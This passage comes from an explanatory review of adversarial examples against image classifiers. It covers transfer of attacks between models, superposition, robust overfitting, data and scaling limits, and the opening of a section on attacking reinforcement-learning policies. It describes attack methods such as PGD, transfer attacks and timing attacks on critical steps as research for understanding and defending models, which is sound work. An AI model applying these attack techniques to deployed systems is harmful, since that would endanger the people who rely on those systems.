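| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (image part) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues found that the basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they disrupted local shape than when they reduced texture, and concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. In further tests, ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

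However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the methods removed different amounts of each. By the researchers' measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the texture filter, at nearly the same setting, left about 52% of the texture. The stronger change may explain part of the larger drop. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could confuse a network for other reasons.

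Comparing people and networks on the same altered images avoids much of this problem and supports part of the original claim. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore depends on texture much more than people do, even if it depends still more on local shape. The evidence no longer supports the stronger view that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture over shape.

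### Does reducing a bias stop attacks?

Geirhos and Michaelis reported that networks trained to use shape were more robust to distortions such as noise, but this doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial attacks. Even for distortions, the role of shape is unclear. Burgert and colleagues cite one study in which training on altered textures may have improved robustness for reasons unrelated to shape, and another in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalises. Their own experiments removed cues from images and did not include adversarial attacks.

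There is also no strong theoretical reason to expect a network that uses shape to resist attack, because the effects of small changes to many pixels can add up to alter its response to an outline, just as they can with a texture.

Conversely, a network can become more robust while the bias remains. When Shah and colleagues used adversarial training on datasets with several simple patterns, the networks combined more of those patterns and moved the boundary further from the data. But they still ignored every complex pattern, so they were less robust than they could have been. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks didn't solve the problem either, because they had all ignored the same patterns.

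The best evidence that reducing a bias can stop worst-case attacks comes from the cluster problems, where training with labels that identify the clusters provably produces a network with nearly the best possible robustness. On real images, both finer labels and the modified activation function made networks more robust to PGD-type attacks without adversarial training. These measurements may overstate robustness, especially for the modified activation function. Min and Vidal note that a large p pushes most neuron outputs and gradients towards zero, which can cause PGD to miss adversarial examples. However, their digit classifiers remained more robust than ordinary ReLU networks under several kinds of attack.

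## Why do attacks on one model also fool others?

An attack on one model often fools another because the two have learned similar functions, including similar mistakes. At least part of this similarity comes from fragile patterns in the data. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. This explanation works well in small networks built to test it, but the evidence that it applies to ordinary image classifiers is weak.

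Szegedy and colleagues showed in their first paper on adversarial examples that attacks transfer between models. Black-box attackers rely on this when they build attacks on a substitute model. Transfer also helps to test explanations of adversarial examples. An attack that exploits a flaw peculiar to one model shouldn't fool others, so transfer suggests a cause that the models share.

Coincidence is not a plausible explanation. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are very unlikely to match. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For two random changes to a CIFAR-10 image, it is typically about 0.02 in size.

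But attacks often fail to transfer, and an explanation has to account for that too. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* describes a large study in which targeted attacks did not transfer between different network designs.

### Patterns, boundaries and representations

If networks rely on the same fragile patterns, an attack that gives a cat image a texture they associate with "deer" should fool every network that uses that texture, and push them all towards "deer". The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support this account, since new networks trained on attacks against an old one learned to recognise real photographs. Nakkiran designed attacks that fool one network but not others, which shows that a network also has weaknesses it doesn't share.

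Another explanation is that different models learn similar decision boundaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports a study in which two models' boundaries were, on average, closer to each other than the inputs were to either boundary. An attack that moves an input a little beyond one model's boundary will then usually cross the other's too. This describes the similarity well but doesn't explain why training puts the boundaries so close together.

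Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argued that similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric while attacks may transfer easily from model A to model B but not from B to A. One-way transfer can still occur between models with similar boundaries if one model is more fragile. Suppose the most damaging direction is the same for both models, but A's boundary is 1.0 away and B's is 1.2 away. A change of length 1.1 in that direction fools A but not B, whichever model the attacker used to compute it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, named two main factors in transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model.

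A third possibility is that models represent images internally in similar ways. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, showed that this isn't necessary. They considered a network with output w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w a list of weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

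(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks agree on every input, so every attack on the input transfers perfectly, however different the representations are. Attacks that change the internal representation directly transfer much less well. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has H dimensions, the best such attack on one network has an average effect on the other of about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5%.

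Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they had targeted, while attacks on internal layers rarely transferred. However, the limit on changes to each value ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these limits were at least eight times the usual one, and the changes may have contained visible traces of the target class.

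Similar representations might still make transfer more likely. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared many standard convolutional networks by scoring how similarly their layers respond to the same images. They could predict transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack, but the results varied between subsets of their data. The scores also ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes any effect of similarity hard to detect.

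### Three concepts in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and linked it to adversarial examples. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store a third concept there if the directions overlap somewhat, and this causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once.

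Suppose the three concepts have the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71).

When an input contains the three concepts with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer holds h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and the network reads concept i back as vᵢ·h. If only concept 3 is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 0.71, −0.71 and 1, so concept 1 seems partly present although it is absent. This effect of one concept on another's readout is called interference.

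Now suppose the network has to identify the strongest concept, and the strengths are 0.5, 0.6 and 0. The readouts are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, so it correctly picks concept 2. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.1, the readouts become 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03. The network then picks concept 1, although concept 2 is still the strongest and the attacker changed neither x₁ nor x₂.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If v₃ is (0.71, 0.71) instead, raising x₃ adds equally to the readouts of concepts 1 and 2 and can't reverse their order. An attack built for one arrangement can therefore fail on another. With the three directions spaced evenly at 120 degrees, each concept lowers the readouts of the other two by half its own strength. The strongest concept then always has the highest readout, so this kind of attack is impossible even though all three directions overlap.

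### Predicting attacks in a synthetic task

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task with a known answer for every input. Each input consists of k blocks of numbers between 0 and 1, many of them zero, and the correct class is the block with the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and computes the scores from there:

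h = Wₑx, z = W_d h.

These networks were more than 95% accurate. A simple sum determines the correct class, so the researchers could check that an attack had not changed that class.

To raise the score of class b relative to class a as much as possible within an L2 budget, the attacker needs a change

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where w_a and w_b are the rows of W_d that compute the two scores. A change δ moves h by Wₑδ and so widens the gap between the scores by (w_b − w_a)·Wₑδ, which is largest when δ points in this direction. In the trained networks, the direction in which a class's inputs enter the layer nearly matched the direction that reads the class out. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to its class's overlap with w_b − w_a, including inputs that belong to neither a nor b.

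The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity to the direction this formula gives of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the network is linear, and for any linear network the formula gives the gradient of the score gap whether or not the concepts overlap. PGD follows gradients, so it should find roughly this direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

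Experiments that varied the overlap are more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, though adding classes also makes the task harder. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

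They also varied how often classes were active together, because networks tend to arrange such classes to limit interference between them. When the inputs were independent, many arrangements worked equally well, so networks with different random starts learned different ones, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

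The 5% result shows that attacks don't always transfer between networks that share predictive patterns. Those networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, but they made different mistakes because they arranged the classes differently. Stevinson and colleagues proved that networks have the same best attacks if their arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection. The reverse isn't true, because the networks in Gupta and colleagues' example compute the same function, and so share every attack, but have different amounts of overlap.

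### From bottlenecks to ordinary networks

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, with a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class a to class b, they measured how strongly the altered pixels pushed each class's score and how much each class's direction overlapped with w_b − w_a. Across the classes other than a and b, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.89 on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions. The correlation also fell in a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33, and clean accuracy was at least 94.5% throughout.

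Part of this correlation comes from how it is measured. The score of class c is w_c·h, so an attack that moves h by Δh changes the score by w_c·Δh. The test therefore compares w_c·Δh with w_c·(w_b − w_a). Any successful attack has to move h towards b and away from a, and in two dimensions Δh can point in few other directions. A narrow bottleneck would therefore tend to produce a high correlation regardless of why the network was easy to attack.

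The small gain in robust accuracy is a bigger problem for the account. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack with perturbations of size 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the attack overturned about 80% of the correct answers in the narrow network and about 85% in the wide one. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose along with clean accuracy, and Stevinson and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity. But removing most of the overlap in the last layer didn't make the network robust either. Overlap in earlier layers might still be responsible, but the bottleneck experiments didn't measure it.

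They also trained transformers without a bottleneck, using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation in the final representation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They got 0.14 with the weight decay used in their other experiments, so it is probably the best guide to a normally trained network with ten classes. Networks with more classes may differ. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable.

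The transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the synthetic networks. For the transformers, Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlaps across random starts, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. But when they started from a transformer trained on millions of other images, accuracy came close to 100% and the arrangement varied randomly between runs. If arrangement in the last layer governs transfer, attacks should carry over poorly between those networks. Measuring this would be a useful test of the theory.

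Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They suggest that it may be the main cause where capacity is tight and matter less elsewhere. Their sufficiency claim applies only to the arrangements their networks learned, since the evenly spaced directions in the example above overlap harmlessly.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

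Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further, arguing that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When each concept was active less often, the networks stored more concepts and became easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues had already found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, though they hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis also found that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which again suggests that the arrangement of concepts matters. Adversarial training reduced the number of concepts per dimension.

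Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so they looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active directions. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They said they could think of no other explanation, but adversarially trained networks might also ignore more of the fine detail in an image, leaving less to reconstruct.

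In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training discards fragile patterns, and that the remaining ones need less overlap. The experiments used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong concepts and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak concepts at all four activity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. However, the weak concepts were very easy targets, because their values never exceeded 0.2, while the attack budget works out at about 0.9 when concepts were least active.

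In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They estimated the effective number of concepts in a layer from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's directions. In small networks, the number usually fell when the task was hard or the network narrow, and rose when the task was easy or the network wide. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and they recommend it only for comparisons. Still, these networks became more robust while parts of them represented more concepts, which is hard to reconcile with superposition being the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet settle the question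 directly, because there is no method for changing superposition in a real network and then measuring its robustness.

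## Is vulnerability a failure to generalise that more data would cure?

More data and larger networks make image classifiers considerably more robust if training includes attacks, but nobody has shown that they cure the vulnerability. Ordinary overfitting can't be the whole cause. An overfitted network does well on its training images but badly on new ones, whereas the CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined did very well on new images and still had no robust accuracy. Poor generalisation may still be involved if the few mistakes a good classifier makes lie close to almost every input, or if learning to resist attacks takes far more examples than learning to label ordinary images.

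### How close the nearest mistake lies

Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image, and a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, these two numbers determine how far the original image is from the nearest error:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point where a fraction μ of the area under the standard normal curve lies to its left. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

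The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move the image across it. But the total length of the noise grows with the number of inputs n, and is about σ√n. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 inputs, that is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore use a change about 167 times shorter than the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the noise is about 5.5 long and the ratio is 24.

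Ford, Gilmer and colleagues compared this formula with trained networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most photographs were close to the predicted line. The networks' error rate in heavy noise is therefore enough to explain why adversarial examples lie so near, without a strangely shaped boundary.

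The formula is less reliable for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one ImageNet photograph, the network called 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image with a different wrong label only 0.024 away.

Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error away very slowly. To double the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 at the same noise level, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Training on noisy images doesn't reduce the error rate nearly that much. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

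### Two spheres

Gilmer had already studied a problem in which a classifier is fragile even when its error rate on clean inputs is extremely low. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere a point came from.

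They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that keeps each point on its own sphere, so the correct answer can't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable for a classifier that makes an appreciable number of mistakes. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, because of the concentration of measure described earlier. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in ten million, this bound is about 0.23.

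In this problem, more data can be a complete cure if the network has a suitable design. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that rotates the input and then computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀².

The network assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly when every weight α lies between 0.59 and 1. When trained on an unlimited supply of new points, it learned such weights and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on only a million points, 325 of its 500 weights fell outside that range, although its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

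The wrong weights do so little harm because a typical point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so its score is close to the average weight. Suppose one weight is 2 and the rest are 0.8. A typical inner point then scores about 0.8, which is correctly below 1. If an attacker moves it about 0.42 in the direction with the wrong weight, the score passes 1. With many wrong weights, a shorter move is enough.

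Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect solution. Further training lowered its average loss but brought adversarial examples back within 1,000 steps. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and errors this rare barely affect it.

Classifiers of real images are more fragile than their clean error rates require. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Adversarial training also makes CIFAR-10 networks more robust while increasing their clean error rate, which couldn't happen if the clean error rate alone determined the distance to errors.

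Errors on noisy images are a better guide to vulnerability, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced those too. However, Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small changes better without being more accurate on noisy images. Robustness also did not carry over to every kind of distribution shift. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an ordinary network was about 85% accurate and an adversarially trained one only 55%.

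### Why robust learning can take more examples

Finding a robust classifier may take many more examples than finding an accurate one, even when a simple robust classifier exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two classes of normally distributed points, centred on θ and −θ. The vector θ has d entries, each about 1 in size, and the noise in each entry of an example has standard deviation σ. The learner multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results to get weights w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x.

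When d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the noise in each entry of a training example is about five times as large as the signal. Yet a learner that uses just one example as its weights labels about 99.99% of new inputs correctly. The signals in the 10,000 entries add up to a score of about 10,000, while the noise mostly cancels and typically shifts the score by only about 2,600.

An attacker who can change every entry by up to 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000 and reverse almost every label, because the weights have an average size of about 4.1, nearly all of it noise. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the average size shrinks to about 1.2, so the same attack lowers the score by about 5,800 and almost every label stays the same. Random errors in the weights hardly matter on ordinary inputs because they cancel, but an attacker can make them add up.

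When σ is about as large as learning from one example allows, the number of examples n needed for robust learning satisfies

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′,

where c and c′ are constants that don't depend on d. The upper limit applies to budgets ε that are neither very small nor above ¼. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method does meaningfully better under attack than always giving the same answer. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that later researchers extended the result to other norms.

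To prove the lower limit, Schmidt and colleagues let the attacker estimate the class centre from the training data, then subtract it from every positive example and add it to every negative one. No learner that has only the training data can then tell the two classes apart. The same change works against every classifier trained on that data, so attacks in this problem transfer even between completely different learning methods.

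The need for extra data depends on the kind of input. In a second problem, every entry is either −1 or 1, and each matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. One training example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, while linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to −1 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example also makes it robust. Building similar thresholds into a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

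Schmidt and colleagues found signs of a data shortage in real adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled almost every training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its clean accuracy on test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

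This explains the limits of adversarial training better than it explains why ordinary networks are fragile. In the worked example above, the learner's score on its single training example is about 260,000, far too high for the attack to reverse. The learner therefore resists attacks on its training data but not on new data, like the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary networks of Szegedy and colleagues did not resist attacks even on their training data, so they had no resistance that more examples could extend to new data.

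The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into the error from mislabelling the original input and the error from changing the answer when an attacker alters that input. The second part doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network can learn to reduce it from unlabelled images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) examines how extra data can reduce an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

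### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can also lose robustness if training continues too long. Ordinary networks rarely have this problem, and engineers often train them until they fit every example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy throughout training, with a budget of 8/255. After 100 passes through the data, they reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Robust accuracy on test images quickly rose to 56.8%, but then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept going down.

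They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on test images under L-infinity attacks.

| | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

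The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by using the test images to choose the best version.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress that researchers had credited to new training methods. TRADES, a leading method at the time that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. With the same network design and attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point. TRADES also overfitted when they let it run to the end.

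Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights or masking out parts of the training images, did no better than stopping early. But combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 59.8%. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but they still lost robustness between those two points.

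Overfitting late in training is therefore a real failure to generalise, but it explains only a limited part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, stopping early recovered about 8 of the 51 percentage points of error under attack. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions on the data and the attack budget, large networks exist that fit attacked training examples almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new ones. The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that training would find them. The paper also concluded that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

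### Does a smooth network have to be large?

Rice and colleagues' wider networks were more robust, and there is a mathematical reason why size might be necessary. A classifier resists small changes if its output changes slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), measures this as the largest change in output per unit of L2 change in the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each must, roughly, satisfy

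Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant of around 1, takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of inputs per example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs each, that is about 154 million parameters. A network with 1.5 million would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Both estimates leave out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the function fits the labels.

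The argument is simplest when the labels are coin tosses. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has almost the same value at most inputs, so a fixed function is unlikely to match many random labels. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and the inputs have d dimensions, its chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

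The theorem relies on three assumptions. The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must change the function only slightly. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions are nearly constant on it, or from a mixture of such distributions. The labels must contain noise, and the function must fit them with error below the noise level. Without noise, a small, smooth function might fit the labels perfectly.

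The noise assumption is a serious obstacle to applying the law to CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants. It requires

n·g² ≥ 4,096 · log(16/δ),

where g is the amount by which the function's average squared error falls below the noise level, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, g must be at least 0.69. Since g can't exceed the variance of the noise, this would require at least 22% of the labels to be wrong at random if they were all −1 or 1. CIFAR-10's labels must be much cleaner than that, because networks predict about 95% of them. With these constants, which may be larger than necessary, the theorem guarantees nothing for a dataset of this size and quality.

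It is also unclear what value of d to use. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold with a smaller "effective" dimension. Salvatore and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 20 for one class of CIFAR-10 photographs. If d were 20, the requirement would drop from 154 million parameters to 1 million.

Bubeck and Sellke made a similar estimate for MNIST. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that at least 10 to 100 billion parameters were needed, when networks being trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative,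 partly because the law concerns L2 changes and training error, while the experiments measured L-infinity attacks on new images.

Even where the law applies, it sets only a minimum size for a robust network. A network with enough parameters can still be fragile, and the implicit bias of training helps determine whether it is. The law covers only networks that fit the noise in their labels, so a smaller network can avoid the minimum by not fitting it. Bubeck and Sellke suggested stopping training before the network fits the noise, and cited the results of Rice and colleagues as support.

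### How far scaling has gone

In 2024, researchers tried to measure directly how much robustness more data and larger networks could provide. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the networks' loss on test images, which combined clean and attacked versions, to the formula

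L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, three points above the previous record. Their fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power. They also tested people on attacked images in a small study and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. They calculated that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in training to match that. This is roughly a billion times what their best network used, or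 about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The forecast extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude, using one family of networks and one training method, so the exact ceiling is very uncertain. A better algorithm could also change the curve, so Bartoldson and colleagues recommended working on algorithms and network designs instead of relying on scale.

People gave the "wrong" answer on about 10% of the attacked images because the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. In one case, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. The benchmark still counts a changed answer on these pictures as a mistake, although they aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here. If all of them are among the 26% of images that the best network got wrong, they account for more than a third of its errors. The network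 would still have failed on the other 16%, which people label correctly.

### Image robustness in 2026

The highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% in 2018 to 74% in 2024, although the 2018 figure comes from a weaker test than AutoAttack. Salvatore and colleagues' best network scored above 70% against AutoAttack, but in March 2026 they described neural networks as still nowhere near as robust as human vision, despite the progress on the RobustBench leaderboard. CIFAR-10 is also an easy test by current standards.

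Training on many more, and more varied, images doesn't seem to be enough to cure vulnerability if the training includes no adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial examples fool CLIP, which learned from an enormous collection of images. They also found that pure noise has a similarity of about 0.25 to a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", not far below the 0.3 typical of photographs. CLIP chooses the caption with the highest similarity, so this small difference may be enough to rank captions correctly. But CLIP dates from 2021, and these measurements don't cover newer vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image.

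### What more data leaves in place

Extra data reduces the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones, which was about 50 percentage points in Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their formula, networks saw almost every image only once, so they had little chance to memorise individual images. The networks' robust accuracy still fell well short of the human score. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the remaining errors, although synthetic images that differ from real ones may explain some.

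The evidence doesn't show that more data or size removes the vulnerability of networks trained without attacks. Adding images that contain the same fragile patterns doesn't train these networks to ignore those patterns. For adversarially trained networks, both data and size help, but the gains measured so far are slow and take a lot of compute.

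## How do small changes to observations mislead a learned policy?

A small change to what a policy observes can make it choose a bad action, much as a small change to a photograph can make a classifier choose a wrong label. The policy then has to continue from the situation its mistake created, whereas a classifier that mislabels one image can still get the next one right. An attacker can wait for the moment when a mistake would do the most harm, or plan a series of mistakes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists observations as one of five things an attacker may target, along with the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself.

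### Lost reward instead of wrong labels

Unlike the photographs in CIFAR-10, which have correct labels, the frames of a video game don't come with correct actions. Several actions are often equally good, so an attack that changes the action may do no harm. Researchers therefore compare a policy's return with and without the attack.

Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. Suppose an attack causes a fatal error with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of surviving 500 steps is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a 90% chance of survival, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 4,700 steps. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies about one in four attacked images.

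The risk in real tasks is usually lower than this, because most steps aren't critical. If only ten of the 500 steps can be fatal, and the attack succeeds at each with probability 1%, the policy survives about 90% of the time. The number of critical steps therefore matters as much as the error rate, and an attacker who can recognise those steps needs to attack only them.

### Early attacks on Atari games

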